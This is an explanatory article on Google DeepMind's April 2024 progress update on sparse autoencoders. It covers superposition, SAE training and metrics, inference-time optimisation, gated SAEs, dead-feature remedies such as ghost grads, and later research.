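# Google DeepMind's April 2024 progress update on sparse autoencoders

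## What the update was and the ideas it builds on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to split the internal activity of a larger network into parts that a person can understand. On April 19, 2024, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team published *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, a collection of research notes on the method. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained network runs by studying the numbers inside it. The update consists of a short summary post and a much longer companion, *Full Post: Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*, which contains the notes. The series' index page, Google DeepMind's *GDM Mech Interp Progress Updates*, lists seven authors for both posts: Arthur Conmy, János Kramár, Tom Lieberum, Neel Nanda, Senthooran Rajamanoharan, Lewis Smith and Vikrant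 Varma.

Google DeepMind presented the notes as work that did not yet meet its bar for a paper: first steps on larger projects, write-ups of small ones, replications and negative results. The team expected some of it to be wrong. It took the format from Anthropic, another AI company, whose interpretability team publishes informal notes. In *Circuits Updates* (2023), Anthropic's team asked readers to treat its results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting, and Google DeepMind borrowed the comparison. The evidence in the notes is therefore uneven, with some findings based on one model and a couple of examples, and others holding up across several models of different sizes.

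The team aimed to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on how SAEs behave. Most of the notes address the second goal. Conmy and Nanda used SAEs to decompose steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's activations to push its output towards some topic or mood. Smith replaced one half of a trained SAE with a search run separately on each input, and also tried SAEs on artificial models whose true features are known. Rajamanoharan worked on features that stop firing during training and tested several of Anthropic's training recommendations. Lieberum used Google's Gemini Ultra model to write explanations of features, and Kramár described software for accessing a model's internals while it runs.

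The summary post also announced a forthcoming paper on "an updated SAE architecture", which the update does not describe. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) introduced this architecture, the gated SAE, later the same month.

### Activations and superposition

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector for each token through a stack of layers. After the last layer, it turns the vector into probabilities for the next token. The vectors it computes in the process are its activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described the running vector as a "residual stream", the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. Each layer takes its input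 from this sum through a linear map and adds its output back, so layers pass information to later layers through the stream.

The residual stream has few dimensions for the amount of information it has to carry. A transformer's MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons, made up of units called neurons) typically each have four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers therefore contain about 100 times more neurons than the stream has dimensions to carry their results. The stream's coordinates also have no special meaning. Rotating the whole space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Reading the stream one coordinate at a time is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

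Neurons look more promising because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately, which makes concepts somewhat more likely to line up with individual neurons. But neurons in language models are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

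The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. In a space of *n* dimensions, only *n* directions can be at right angles to each other, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, which means that when one concept is active, others appear to be slightly active too. If each concept is rare, few are active together and there is little interference.

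Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed this happening in networks small enough to draw. They trained a network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and varied how often the features were zero. When the features were nearly always nonzero, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

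In the pentagon, neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a feature active at strength 1 also produces readings of about 0.31 along each neighbouring direction and about −0.81 along the two directions further away. A ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the negative readings. The 0.31 readings remain as interference unless the network filters them out with a threshold.

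These were toy networks trained on synthetic data, and Elhage and colleagues were unsure how far the results would carry over to real networks. Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that a faithful and interpretable decomposition would be useful even if superposition did not explain some of the model's computation, so the case for SAEs does not depend entirely on whether the results carry over.

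### The standard sparse autoencoder

If a model does store concepts as overlapping directions, the task is to recover the directions from the activations alone. Bricken and colleagues wrote the decomposition they were looking for as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here x is an activation vector and b is a constant offset. Each dᵢ is a direction of length 1, and fᵢ(x) measures how strongly that direction is present on this input, with zero meaning absent. A direction together with its activation is a feature, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Because the dictionary holds many more directions than x has dimensions, infinitely many combinations would reproduce x exactly. To narrow the choice, the method requires sparsity, which means that nearly all the fᵢ(x) should be zero on any given input.

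Finding the sparsest combination exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known method does it efficiently in every case. Approximate methods have existed for decades, and Bricken and colleagues tried several before choosing the simpler autoencoder for two reasons. An autoencoder can handle very large datasets (they used 8 billion activation vectors), and they worried that a stronger algorithm might find features that the model itself can't access. An SAE's encoder resembles one of the model's own MLP layers, so it should be about as good at picking features out of superposition.

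The encoder computes all the feature activations in one step:

f(x) = ReLU(W(x − b) + c)

W is a matrix of learned weights and c is a vector of learned offsets. In effect, each feature has its own detector, which takes a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries and outputs zero unless the sum exceeds a threshold. The decoder then multiplies each feature's direction by that feature's activation, sums the results and adds b to get the reconstruction x̂.

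For training, researchers run a large amount of text through the language model, record its activations at one chosen place, and adjust the SAE to make this loss small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term of the training loss is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, the sum of the feature activations multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher sets. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Nobody labels concepts in advance, and the language model stays unchanged.

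Every dᵢ must have length 1 because the SAE could otherwise lower the penalty by shrinking all its activations and lengthening the directions to compensate, without reducing the number of active features. Researchers want few active features, but they penalize the size of the activations because a count has no useful gradient to train on. This penalty causes shrinkage, a systematic underestimate of feature activations, which the gated SAE was designed to remove.

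Bricken and colleagues trained an SAE on a one-layer model, and one of the features they examined responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% of those where its activation is above 5. When the researchers removed the feature's contribution, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters. This is particularly strong evidence that the model uses the feature, because the SAE's training includes no information about what the model does with its activations afterwards. A feature that only reflected patterns in the text would not be expected to pass this test.

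### Measuring an SAE: L0 and loss recovered

The training loss does not measure interpretability, and checking features by hand is slow, so researchers rely on two quick metrics. Lieberum called these highly imperfect proxies in his note for the update.

L0 is the average number of features active on an input. The SAEs that Conmy and Nanda trained on the residual stream of GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, had 131,072 features and an L0 of about 60, so roughly one feature in 2,200 was active on a typical token. Bricken and colleagues had recommended an L0 of 10 to 20, but Google DeepMind considered the higher figure reasonable because GPT-2 XL is so much more complex than a one-layer transformer.

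Loss recovered measures how well the language model still works when it has to rely on the SAE's reconstruction. The researcher runs the model, swaps the real activations for x̂ at the chosen place, lets the remaining layers carry on, and records the model's average prediction loss. Rajamanoharan and colleagues give the definition as

loss recovered = 1 − (loss with SAE − normal loss) / (loss with zeros − normal loss)

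"Loss with zeros" is the model's loss when its activations are replaced with a vector of zeros (zero ablation). A perfect SAE scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

For one of the GPT-2 XL SAEs, the normal loss was 2.88. Splicing in the SAE raised it to 3.06, an increase of 0.18, while using zeros instead raised it above 10, an increase of at least 7.12. The ratio of the two increases is about 0.025, so the loss recovered was about 97.5%.

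The damage is not trivial, despite the near-perfect score. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct next token, so an extra 0.18 typically lowers that probability by about a sixth. The score is high because its denominator is the increase in loss from zeroing the residual stream. That increase is very large, since zeroing destroys everything the model has computed up to that point. At a place where zeroing raised the loss by only 0.9, the same 0.18 increase would score 80%.

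In a footnote to Rajamanoharan's note on dead features, the team itself warned that scores from different places in a model, or from models of different depths, are hard to compare. Zero ablation of the residual stream is extremely destructive, whereas zeroing a single MLP layer other than the first or last usually does little in a deep model. The effect of removing one such layer also tends to fall as models get deeper. Bricken and colleagues had reported 79% for the main SAE they trained on their one-layer model's MLP. The GPT-2 XL SAE's higher score does not show that it was better, since Google DeepMind did not consider it particularly high-quality and most of its features were dead.

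For larger models, Rajamanoharan plotted the plain increase in loss instead. This has the opposite fault of ignoring how much the component matters to the model, and the team said it had not yet found a fully satisfactory measure. Loss recovered still remained in use, including in the gated SAE paper, where its fault matters less because the SAEs being compared were trained at the same place in the same model.

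Two months later, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) made the same objection and proposed measuring instead how much training compute a language model would need to reach the loss that remains after the SAE is inserted. For a 16-million-feature SAE inserted into GPT-4, this was 10% of GPT-4's own compute, which makes the result look much worse than a percentage in the high nineties does. The measure requires knowing how loss falls with compute for the model in question, which outside researchers often cannot find out.

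### Software for reaching inside a model

Splicing in an SAE means interrupting a model partway through its computation, and Kramár's note explains how to do that in JAX, Google DeepMind's main machine-learning library. The method uses a greenlet, a piece of code that can pause and hand control back to whatever called it. When the model runs inside a greenlet, a researcher can step through its activations in an ordinary loop and change any of them before the computation resumes. Automatic edits insert the pauses into the model's source code as it loads, so nobody has to maintain a separate copy. The note also covers compilation, which JAX repeats whenever the shape of the input changes. Writing a model's identical layers as a single loop makes compilation faster, but collecting activations from the loop could exhaust the memory by storing every layer's values. Kramár found a way to keep only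 the values from the layers a researcher asks for, and preliminary tests on models such as Pythia 12B showed compile times several times shorter.

Unlike the rest of the update, this note was meant for all interpretability researchers, not just those working on SAEs. In an edit to the post dated July 31, 2024, the team announced that it had released the software as an open-source library. The library, *Mishax*, includes the greenlet and code-editing tools and a worked example on Gemma, Google DeepMind's family of open models. Its documentation advises using the code edits sparingly, since careless use can make a codebase harder to maintain.

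## Choosing features and measuring them: inference-time optimisation and gated autoencoders

In his note for Google DeepMind's update, Lewis Smith pointed out that an SAE solves two problems that the older literature on sparse representations treats separately. Sparse coding means learning a dictionary of directions from data, while sparse approximation means finding a few coefficients that rebuild a given input well from a fixed dictionary. The SAE's decoder is the learned dictionary, and its encoder is a fast, rough method of sparse approximation. Researchers could therefore replace the encoder with any other sparse approximation method when they compute the reconstruction to splice into a running model.

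Smith called this substitution inference-time optimisation (ITO). It keeps a trained SAE's dictionary, discards the encoder and uses an optimisation algorithm to find the coefficients for each input. He wanted it mainly for measuring the quality of dictionaries. One SAE may recover more loss than another because its directions are better or because its encoder is better, and running the same algorithm on both dictionaries makes it possible to compare the directions alone. Some applications, such as steering, use only the directions.

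### Matching pursuit and gradient pursuit

For an input x and a dictionary of directions dᵢ of length 1, the task is to find coefficients aᵢ that minimise

‖x − Σᵢ aᵢ dᵢ‖², with at most k of the aᵢ nonzero and none negative

Solving this exactly is impractical, so the usual methods are greedy. Matching pursuit keeps track of a residual, the part of the input not yet explained, which starts as the whole input. At each of k steps, it picks the direction that has the largest inner product with the residual, uses that inner product as the coefficient, and subtracts the direction times its coefficient from the residual.

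Matching pursuit never revises a coefficient, which causes errors when directions overlap. For example, if the directions are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the input is 1 times the first plus 0.5 times the second, or (1.3, 0.4), then the inner products are 1.3 and 1.1. The algorithm picks the first direction and gives it a coefficient of 1.3, which is 0.3 too high because the second direction also points partly along the first. The residual is now (0, 0.4), and its inner product with the second direction is 0.32, so the second coefficient is 0.32 instead of 0.5. This leaves an error of length 0.24, even though the two directions can rebuild the input perfectly.

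Orthogonal matching pursuit solves the problem by refitting all the chosen coefficients by least squares after every pick, which in the example gives exactly 1 and 0.5. But the usual implementations rely on matrix decompositions, which run poorly on the GPUs and TPUs that language models use. Smith wanted to splice the result into a model without moving data off the chip, so he chose gradient pursuit, an algorithm that Blumensath and Davies published in 2008. After each pick, it moves all the chosen coefficients one step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. That direction costs almost nothing to find, because it consists of the inner products that the algorithm has just computed, restricted to the chosen directions. Write gᵢ for these inner products, r for the residual and c for Σᵢ gᵢ dᵢ. The step size that reduces the error most is then

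(c · r) / (c · c)

Smith kept the coefficients from going negative by picking the direction with the largest inner product, instead of the largest absolute value, and resetting any coefficient that a step had pushed below zero.

In the example, gradient pursuit also reaches coefficients of 1.3 and 0.32 after two steps. The first step leaves a residual at right angles to the first direction, so the second step doesn't change that direction's coefficient. The second step does change the residual, whose inner product with the first direction becomes −0.192. A third step lowers 1.3 to about 1.11, a fourth raises 0.32 to about 0.44, and further steps approach 1 and 0.5. With a large dictionary, each step usually adds a new direction while correcting the coefficients of earlier ones, so the last directions added are corrected least.

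The matching-pursuit pseudocode in the post has an error. It uses the absolute value of the inner product as the coefficient, so when the inner product is negative, it adds a direction it should subtract. The gradient-pursuit code does not take the absolute value and so avoids this error.

### What ITO showed about dictionaries

Smith applied gradient pursuit to the dictionaries of several SAEs trained with different L1 penalties on the MLP neurons of a one-layer model. At a given L0, ITO generally recovered clearly more loss than the SAEs' own encoders, as expected from a stronger algorithm. A random dictionary of the same size did very badly, so the learned directions were essential.

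Surprisingly, the best dictionary came from an SAE with an L0 of 99. It beat the dictionaries of sparser SAEs even when ITO could use only a few features per input. Smith checked this by keeping the original encoder and setting all but its k largest activations to zero. An SAE trained with roughly 100 active features and then limited to the 20 largest recovered more loss than one trained to use 20. He reported similar results at other sites and in larger models, and suggested training SAEs at a higher L0 than seems best for interpretability and reducing it afterwards.

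Part of this may be an artefact of how L0 counts activations. Standard SAEs often have many tiny activations that count towards L0 but contribute little to the reconstruction, so an L0 of 99 may overstate how many features matter. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saw the same pattern in the gated SAE paper and warned that it could be such an artefact.

ITO also selects different features than the encoder does. Smith compared the two methods on one arbitrarily chosen feature of an SAE with an L0 of about 40, and set ITO to the same L0. The activations from the two methods were highly correlated when the feature was strongly present but barely correlated when it was weak. He inspected a few features by hand and saw no obvious difference in interpretability. This is limited evidence, because the methods disagree mostly on weak activations, where meaning is hardest to judge.

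A commenter on the post suspected that ITO mostly relearned the encoder and gained its advantage from uninterpretable adjustments to weak activations. If so, setting activations below a small threshold to zero should remove the advantage. Smith was confident that it would not. He had tried letting the encoder choose the features and optimising only their coefficients, and had separately tried rescaling the encoder's output to correct for shrinkage. Gradient pursuit consistently beat both, so it must also have been choosing features that reconstruct better. He added that gradient pursuit rarely assigns small coefficients, which are hard to avoid with an encoder. Smith gave no figures in his reply, but the first comparison is enough to answer the objection as far as reconstruction is concerned. He said the team had not run the blinded comparison needed to settle whether the features are also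 better for interpretability.

Bricken and colleagues' worry about stronger algorithms also applies to ITO, since a language model cannot run an iterative search. Smith thought the worry was weaker for ITO than for a method that also learns its dictionary by search, because ITO takes its directions from an ordinary SAE. In the comments he called the argument fairly reasonable but said he had seen no empirical evidence for or against it. He thought training with gradient pursuit from the start was worth exploring.

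### Shrinkage and the gated encoder

The gated SAE keeps a one-pass encoder and tries to repair it. Its target is shrinkage, which a single feature is enough to demonstrate. Suppose the true activation is 1 and the SAE outputs f, with an L1 penalty of strength 1. The training loss is

(1 − f)² + f

The loss, (1 − f)² + f, is lowest at f = 1/2, where its derivative, −2(1 − f) + 1, is zero. The SAE could reconstruct the input perfectly with f = 1, but the loss would then be 1, compared with 0.75 at f = 1/2. One feature is active in both cases, so shrinking its activation distorts the reconstruction without making the representation sparser.

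Rajamanoharan and colleagues traced the problem to the encoder's two roles. It detects which features are present, which needs a sparsity penalty, and it estimates how strong they are, which the penalty only harms. They gave each role its own path:

gate = 1 if W_gate(x − b) + b_gate > 0, otherwise 0

magnitude = ReLU(W_mag(x − b) + b_mag)

The feature's activation is the product of the two paths' outputs. Separate weights for the paths would make the whole SAE 50% larger, so each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by a learned positive number. This leaves only two extra parameters per feature. In a test on a one-layer model, fully separate weights did slightly worse than shared ones.

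Training the gate takes some care, because a function that jumps from 0 to 1 has no useful gradient. The loss therefore uses π, the value that the gate compares with zero, and has three terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ ReLU(πᵢ) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(π))‖²

The first term is the usual reconstruction error, computed from the gated activations. The second applies the L1 penalty to the positive part of π. These two terms alone would only push the gate's offsets towards closing the gate, so the third term also trains the positive part of π to give a good reconstruction. The L1 penalty shrinks these values, which would bias the dictionary if the decoder could adapt to them. The third term therefore uses a frozen copy of the decoder that passes no gradient back to the original. Unfreezing it made the SAEs worse. The extra reconstruction adds about 50% to the compute of each training step.

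When the two paths share directions, they reduce to a single encoder with a different activation function, the JumpReLU, which outputs zero for inputs up to a threshold θ and passes larger inputs through unchanged. Suppose the two paths use the same scale, with an offset of −1 for the gate and 0 for the magnitude. The gate then opens only when a feature's reading along its direction is above 1, so θ is 1. A reading of 0.9 gives 0, and a reading of 1.2 gives 1.2. An ordinary ReLU with its cutoff at 1 would output only 0.2 for the second reading, because it subtracts the cutoff.

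In an appendix to the paper, Nanda explains why this matters under superposition. He imagines a feature whose reading has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the feature is absent, because of interference, and a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU with its cutoff at 0 fires on half the inputs where the feature is absent. Moving the cutoff to 1 reduces this to about 16%, but also lowers every genuine reading by 1. A JumpReLU can use the higher cutoff without lowering the readings. Nanda describes this as an untested picture for building intuition.

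### How much the gate helped

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested gated SAEs on GELU-1L (a one-layer model), Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. In the two larger models, they tested them on MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream at several depths. Gated SAEs take more compute to train, so they gave the baseline SAEs 50% more features to compensate. A typical Gemma comparison used 196,608 baseline features and 131,072 gated ones.

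At many sites the gated SAEs needed about half the L0 for the same fidelity. In the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-7B, a baseline SAE with an L0 of 27.8 recovered 97.15% of the loss, and a gated SAE with an L0 of 12.3 recovered 97.14%. The gated design was a Pareto improvement at every site tested in Pythia and at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites in Gemma. Some of the wider gaps are partly due to baselines that trained badly. At layer 6 of Gemma's residual stream, a gated SAE with an L0 of 4.3 roughly matched a baseline with an L0 of 25.4, but 61% of that baseline's features were dead.

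Shrinkage largely disappeared in the gated SAEs. The paper measures it by comparing the size of an SAE's reconstructions with the size that would minimise their error. In the layer 20 pair, the reconstructions were 88% of that size for the baseline and 99.7% for the gated SAE.

Correcting the size of activations accounted for only a small part of the gain, however. As a control on GELU-1L, the researchers froze a trained baseline SAE and learned a new scale and offset for each feature's magnitude. This "rescale and shift" version removed shrinkage but closed little of the gap to the gated SAE. Since it kept the baseline's feature directions, they concluded that the gated SAE had learned better directions.

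To check whether the features still made sense to people, five raters judged 150 features from Pythia and seven judged 192 from Gemma, in random order and without knowing which design each came from. On a scale where "no" was 0, "maybe" was 1 and "yes" was 2, gated features scored 0.13 higher on average (90% confidence interval 0 to 0.26, p = 0.060). The paper claims only that the two designs are comparable. The raters looked mainly at each feature's strongest activations, so the study provides less evidence about weak activations.

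In an appendix to the paper, Smith used ITO again to compare the dictionaries without their encoders. Gated dictionaries had a small advantage at most sparsity levels. But the best baseline dictionary, again from the SAE with an L0 of about 99, came close to the best gated one, from an SAE with an L0 of 20 or 30 (the paper gives both figures). A standard SAE could therefore learn nearly as good a dictionary if its L1 penalty was weak. The gated SAE learned its dictionary at a low L0, and its encoder came much closer than the standard one to what ITO could achieve.

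### Later designs

Newer designs soon overtook the gated SAE. In June 2024, OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* introduced the TopK SAE for language models, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 directly and needs no L1 penalty. With equal numbers of features, it matched gated SAEs on reconstruction error and damaged the language model's predictions less. Google DeepMind switched to the JumpReLU SAE the same year. It learns each feature's threshold directly and penalises the number of active features instead of the size of their activations. In August 2024, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large open collection of JumpReLU SAEs for the Gemma 2 models.

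Later, Matryoshka SAEs used nested dictionaries in which the smaller ones must also reconstruct the input by themselves. They aim to reduce feature absorption, where a general feature stops firing on inputs that a more specific feature covers. In 2025, when the team had become less interested in improving the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues called Matryoshka SAEs an optimistic sign. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared standard, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs, but not gated SAEs.

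The matching-pursuit SAE in that list is based on the idea Smith had left for later. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had given the name "amortisation gap" to the accuracy an encoder loses by computing its answer in one pass. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Costa, Fel and colleagues built matching pursuit into the encoder during training and tested the result on images of handwritten digits. They found that one-pass encoders tend to learn dictionaries of nearly perpendicular directions. Their version learned directions that overlapped more, chose less redundant ones for each image, and reconstructed the images better at every sparsity level tested. A companion paper, *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), showed that users can also change its L0 after training.

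Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, used matching pursuit to build dictionaries in about 1% of the time needed to train an SAE. Each dictionary consists of activations taken from the model, and it grows whenever matching pursuit reconstructs a new activation too poorly. The shorter build time let them make a dictionary for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters. On Pythia models, the reconstructions were generally better than those of standard SAEs but worse than those of TopK SAEs. On Gemma 2 2B, they were substantially worse than those of existing SAEs.

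Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) provided evidence on the worry about iterative search. In *SynthSAEBench*, they tested SAE designs on large synthetic datasets whose true features they knew. Matching-pursuit SAEs improved their reconstructions by exploiting the noise from superposition, without learning the true features. The result shows that a stronger encoder can score better for the wrong reason, though the data did not come from a language model.

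In *Sparse but Wrong*, the same researchers, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), also returned to the question of which L0 to train at. They built a toy model with 50 correlated features, 11 of them active on average. An SAE trained at an L0 of 11 recovered the features exactly. When the L0 was 5, the SAE blended correlated features together, but it reconstructed the data better than the true dictionary at the same L0, with a squared error of 2.73 against 4.88. Starting at an L0 of 20 and lowering it to 11 during training still recovered the right features, but starting at 2 and raising it did not.

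This supports Smith's advice to train at a higher L0 and reduce it later. However, the dictionary trained at a low L0 gave the better reconstruction at a low L0 in the toy model, but the worse one in Smith's sweep. The L1 penalty may explain the difference, since Smith's SAEs needed a strong penalty to reach a low L0, while the toy experiment used BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty.

In two small language models, Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAE features were most useful for classifying text at an L0 of around 200, whereas many open SAEs have an L0 below 100. Their toy-model result also weakens the main evidence for the gated SAE and its successors, because a dictionary of blended features can score better than the correct one on a plot of fidelity against sparsity.

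## Dead features, toy models and automated explanations

A wide dictionary is only useful if its features fire. Dead features have almost stopped firing and no longer learn anything. They made up most of Conmy and Nanda's GPT-2 XL SAE, and *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* cites an Anthropic SAE in which only 12 million of 34 million features were alive. In his note for Google DeepMind's update, Rajamanoharan called dead features a major open problem in SAE training.

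### Why features die and how to revive them

The L1 penalty pushes a feature's activation down whenever the feature fires, and the ReLU passes no gradient back while the feature is off. A feature that fires too rarely therefore gets almost no signal that could make it useful again. In its February 2024 update, Anthropic wrote that the features that die are typically those that never learned a useful direction. When they fire, they add to the penalty without improving the reconstruction, so training stops them from firing.

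This account also explained an odd result from Nanda's replication of Bricken and colleagues' work. The encoder weights of the nearly dead features all pointed in almost the same direction, even across training runs, while their decoder directions looked random. Anthropic traced the shared direction to neurons that are weakly active on all text. Because these neurons give the encoder a nearly constant input, a suitable weight on them has the same effect as lowering the feature's offset.

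Google DeepMind's default remedy for dead features was resampling, which Bricken and colleagues had also used. At intervals during training, the researcher gives the dead features new encoder and decoder weights, chosen to represent inputs that the live features reconstruct badly.

In January 2024, Jermyn and Templeton at Anthropic proposed "ghost grads", an extra term in the training loss that gives dead features a gradient. It works as follows:

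1. Run the SAE as usual and compute the residual, x − x̂.
2. Run only the dead features, with an exponential function in place of the ReLU. A feature counts as dead if it has not fired for 2 million tokens.
3. Scale the dead features' combined output to half the length of the residual.
4. Compute the squared error between this output and the residual.
5. Scale that error to the size of the ordinary reconstruction error and add it to the loss.

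The exponential is always positive and increasing, so even a feature far below its threshold gets a gradient. Since the scaled output is shorter than the residual, the extra term tends to push dead features towards firing. It also turns their directions towards what the live features have missed. Anthropic reported that few or no features stayed dead, and that the SAEs did at least as well as SAEs trained with resampling that had the same number of live features.

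### The rescaling fix

Google DeepMind found that ghost grads beat training without any remedy for dead features, but typically recovered less loss at a given L0 than resampling did. Rajamanoharan differentiated the loss term that ghost grads add and found that each dead feature's update grew as the number of dead features fell.

The cause is the fixed output length in step 3. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the dead features contribute equally and in the same direction. If 1,000 features are dead, each supplies a thousandth of the required output. If only one is dead, it has to supply all of it, so the scale factor, and therefore the feature's gradient, is 1,000 times larger. Rajamanoharan saw no reason why reviving one feature should depend on how many others were dead.

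His fix was to multiply the ghost grads term by the fraction of features that are dead. In an SAE with 10,000 features, this multiplier is 0.1 when 1,000 are dead and 0.0001 when one is dead, which cancels the thousandfold difference in the example.

The fix also suggested why removing a bug from Anthropic's code had made results worse. The bug had marked every feature as dead at the start of training, and Rajamanoharan conjectured that this had helped by shrinking the oversized updates. His experiments were consistent with this. With the original loss, results improved steadily as he extended the period in which all features counted as dead from 0 to 100,000 steps, but with the rescaled loss, the length of the period made little difference.

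Rescaled ghost grads consistently beat the original on models from GELU-1L to Pythia-2.8B and performed about as well as resampling. Resampling did comparatively better on MLP neurons, and ghost grads on MLP outputs. This surprised the team, because the outputs are just a linear map of the neurons plus a constant, and they suspected imperfect tuning. With ghost grads, training occasionally diverged when a supposedly dead feature fired strongly and the exponential became very large, until Rajamanoharan capped the function at 1. The team saw no compelling reason to switch to ghost grads and kept using resampling.

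### What later training recipes do

Anthropic was already moving away from ghost grads. Its February update had reported little benefit on larger models, and in Anthropic's March update, after bug fixes and other changes, several earlier improvements no longer made a meaningful difference. The recipe that Anthropic published in April 2024 uses neither resampling nor ghost grads, because fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training. Its most important change was to let decoder directions have any length and to include that length in the sparsity penalty:

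λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

Because the penalty now includes the length, the length no longer has to be fixed at 1. The recipe also starts λ at zero and raises it over the first 5% of training. This fits the February account of how features die, since features have time to learn a direction before the penalty reaches full strength. Anthropic had not tested every choice separately, so the low death rate cannot be attributed to any one of them.

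OpenAI kept the idea behind ghost grads in a simpler form. Its auxiliary loss, AuxK, typically trains 512 dead features at a time to reconstruct the residual left by the main reconstruction, and adds their error to the main loss with a weight of about 1/32. AuxK does not force their output to a fixed length, so it avoids the problem that Rajamanoharan found. OpenAI also initialized each feature's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction. Up to 90% of features died in its tests without such measures, while 7% were dead in the 16-million-feature SAE it trained with them.

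Anthropic's January 2025 recipe adds a small penalty for features that do not fire, and sets the starting offsets so that about 10,000 features fire on each input. Such measures still matter in 2026. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) tested SAEs on Qwen3-8B, an open language model, with and without the auxiliary loss. Without it, 61% to 83% of the features in standard SAEs were dead, depending on the layer, compared with almost none when it was on. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) used the same kind of loss to cut dead features from 29% to 0.4% in SAEs for medical search.

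Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, showed that many features are dead before training starts. They split the input to feature i's activation function into a constant part and a part that varies with the input:

wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ)

Here wᵢ is the feature's encoder weights and μ is the average activation vector. Suppose one coordinate of x is always near 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A weight of −0.01 on that coordinate adds about −10 to the feature's pre-activation on every input, so the feature never fires, while a weight of +0.01 makes it fire on every input.

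The paper measures the severity of the problem as γ, the length of μ divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. For a ReLU SAE, it derives the share of features that start out dead on a sample of 100,000 inputs as roughly Φ(−4.26/γ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share is about 0.001% at γ = 1 and 39% at γ = 15, which is roughly the γ of the protein model AlphaFold3. More features start out dead in TopK SAEs, because features must also compete to be among the k largest.

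AuxK speeds up the recovery of features that lose this competition, but not of those whose input is always negative. Subtracting μ from the data first helps with both kinds. On AlphaFold3, this cut the share of features dead at the start from 98% to under 5% without any auxiliary loss. The problem is milder in language models, where Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every model they tested.

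### Replicating Anthropic's February advice

Rajamanoharan also tested several training changes from Anthropic's February 2024 update and adopted one, which was to set beta1 to zero in Adam, the standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights. Adam follows a running average of recent gradients, and beta1 controls how much past gradients count. At zero, Adam uses only the current gradient. In his experiments, beta1 = 0 sometimes gave better results than 0.99 and never gave worse ones, so the team made it their default. The benefit seems to depend on the rest of the set-up. Anthropic soon found that beta1 = 0 no longer made a difference and used 0.9 in its April recipe, and OpenAI found no major gain from tuning beta1.

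Letting decoder directions have a length of at most 1, instead of exactly 1, had no effect on performance. The L1 penalty was meant to push useful features up to full length and leave useless ones short. With a small amount of weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, the features did split into these two groups, roughly according to how much each contributed to the reconstruction, but the SAEs still performed no better. Anthropic's April recipe differs in that it removes the limit on length and includes the length in the penalty.

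Removing the offset b that the SAE subtracts before encoding brought no gain either. Results were slightly worse with beta1 at 0.99 and about the same at 0. The two versions can represent exactly the same functions, because

W(x − b) + c = Wx + (c − Wb)

so the choice can only affect how training proceeds. Simon and colleagues' results suggest when it might matter: if the average activation is large, b has to learn it before many dead features can recover.

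### Toy models with known features

Rajamanoharan judged all these changes by loss recovered and L0, but these metrics cannot show whether an SAE has found the features the model uses. Smith therefore looked for small models with known features, where experiments would also run faster.

Smith began with the network from *Toy Models of Superposition* and found it too easy. SAEs usually recovered its features perfectly without resampling or ghost grads, which SAEs on language models tend to need. The results also changed abruptly at the true number of features as he varied the SAE's width and sparsity penalty. The team had never seen such a clean transition in a language model. Anthropic had looked for a similar bend in small networks that classify handwritten digits, and reported in its January 2024 update that there was none. Recovery became harder when the toy network had many features per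 dimension, but Smith was unsure how much this meant.

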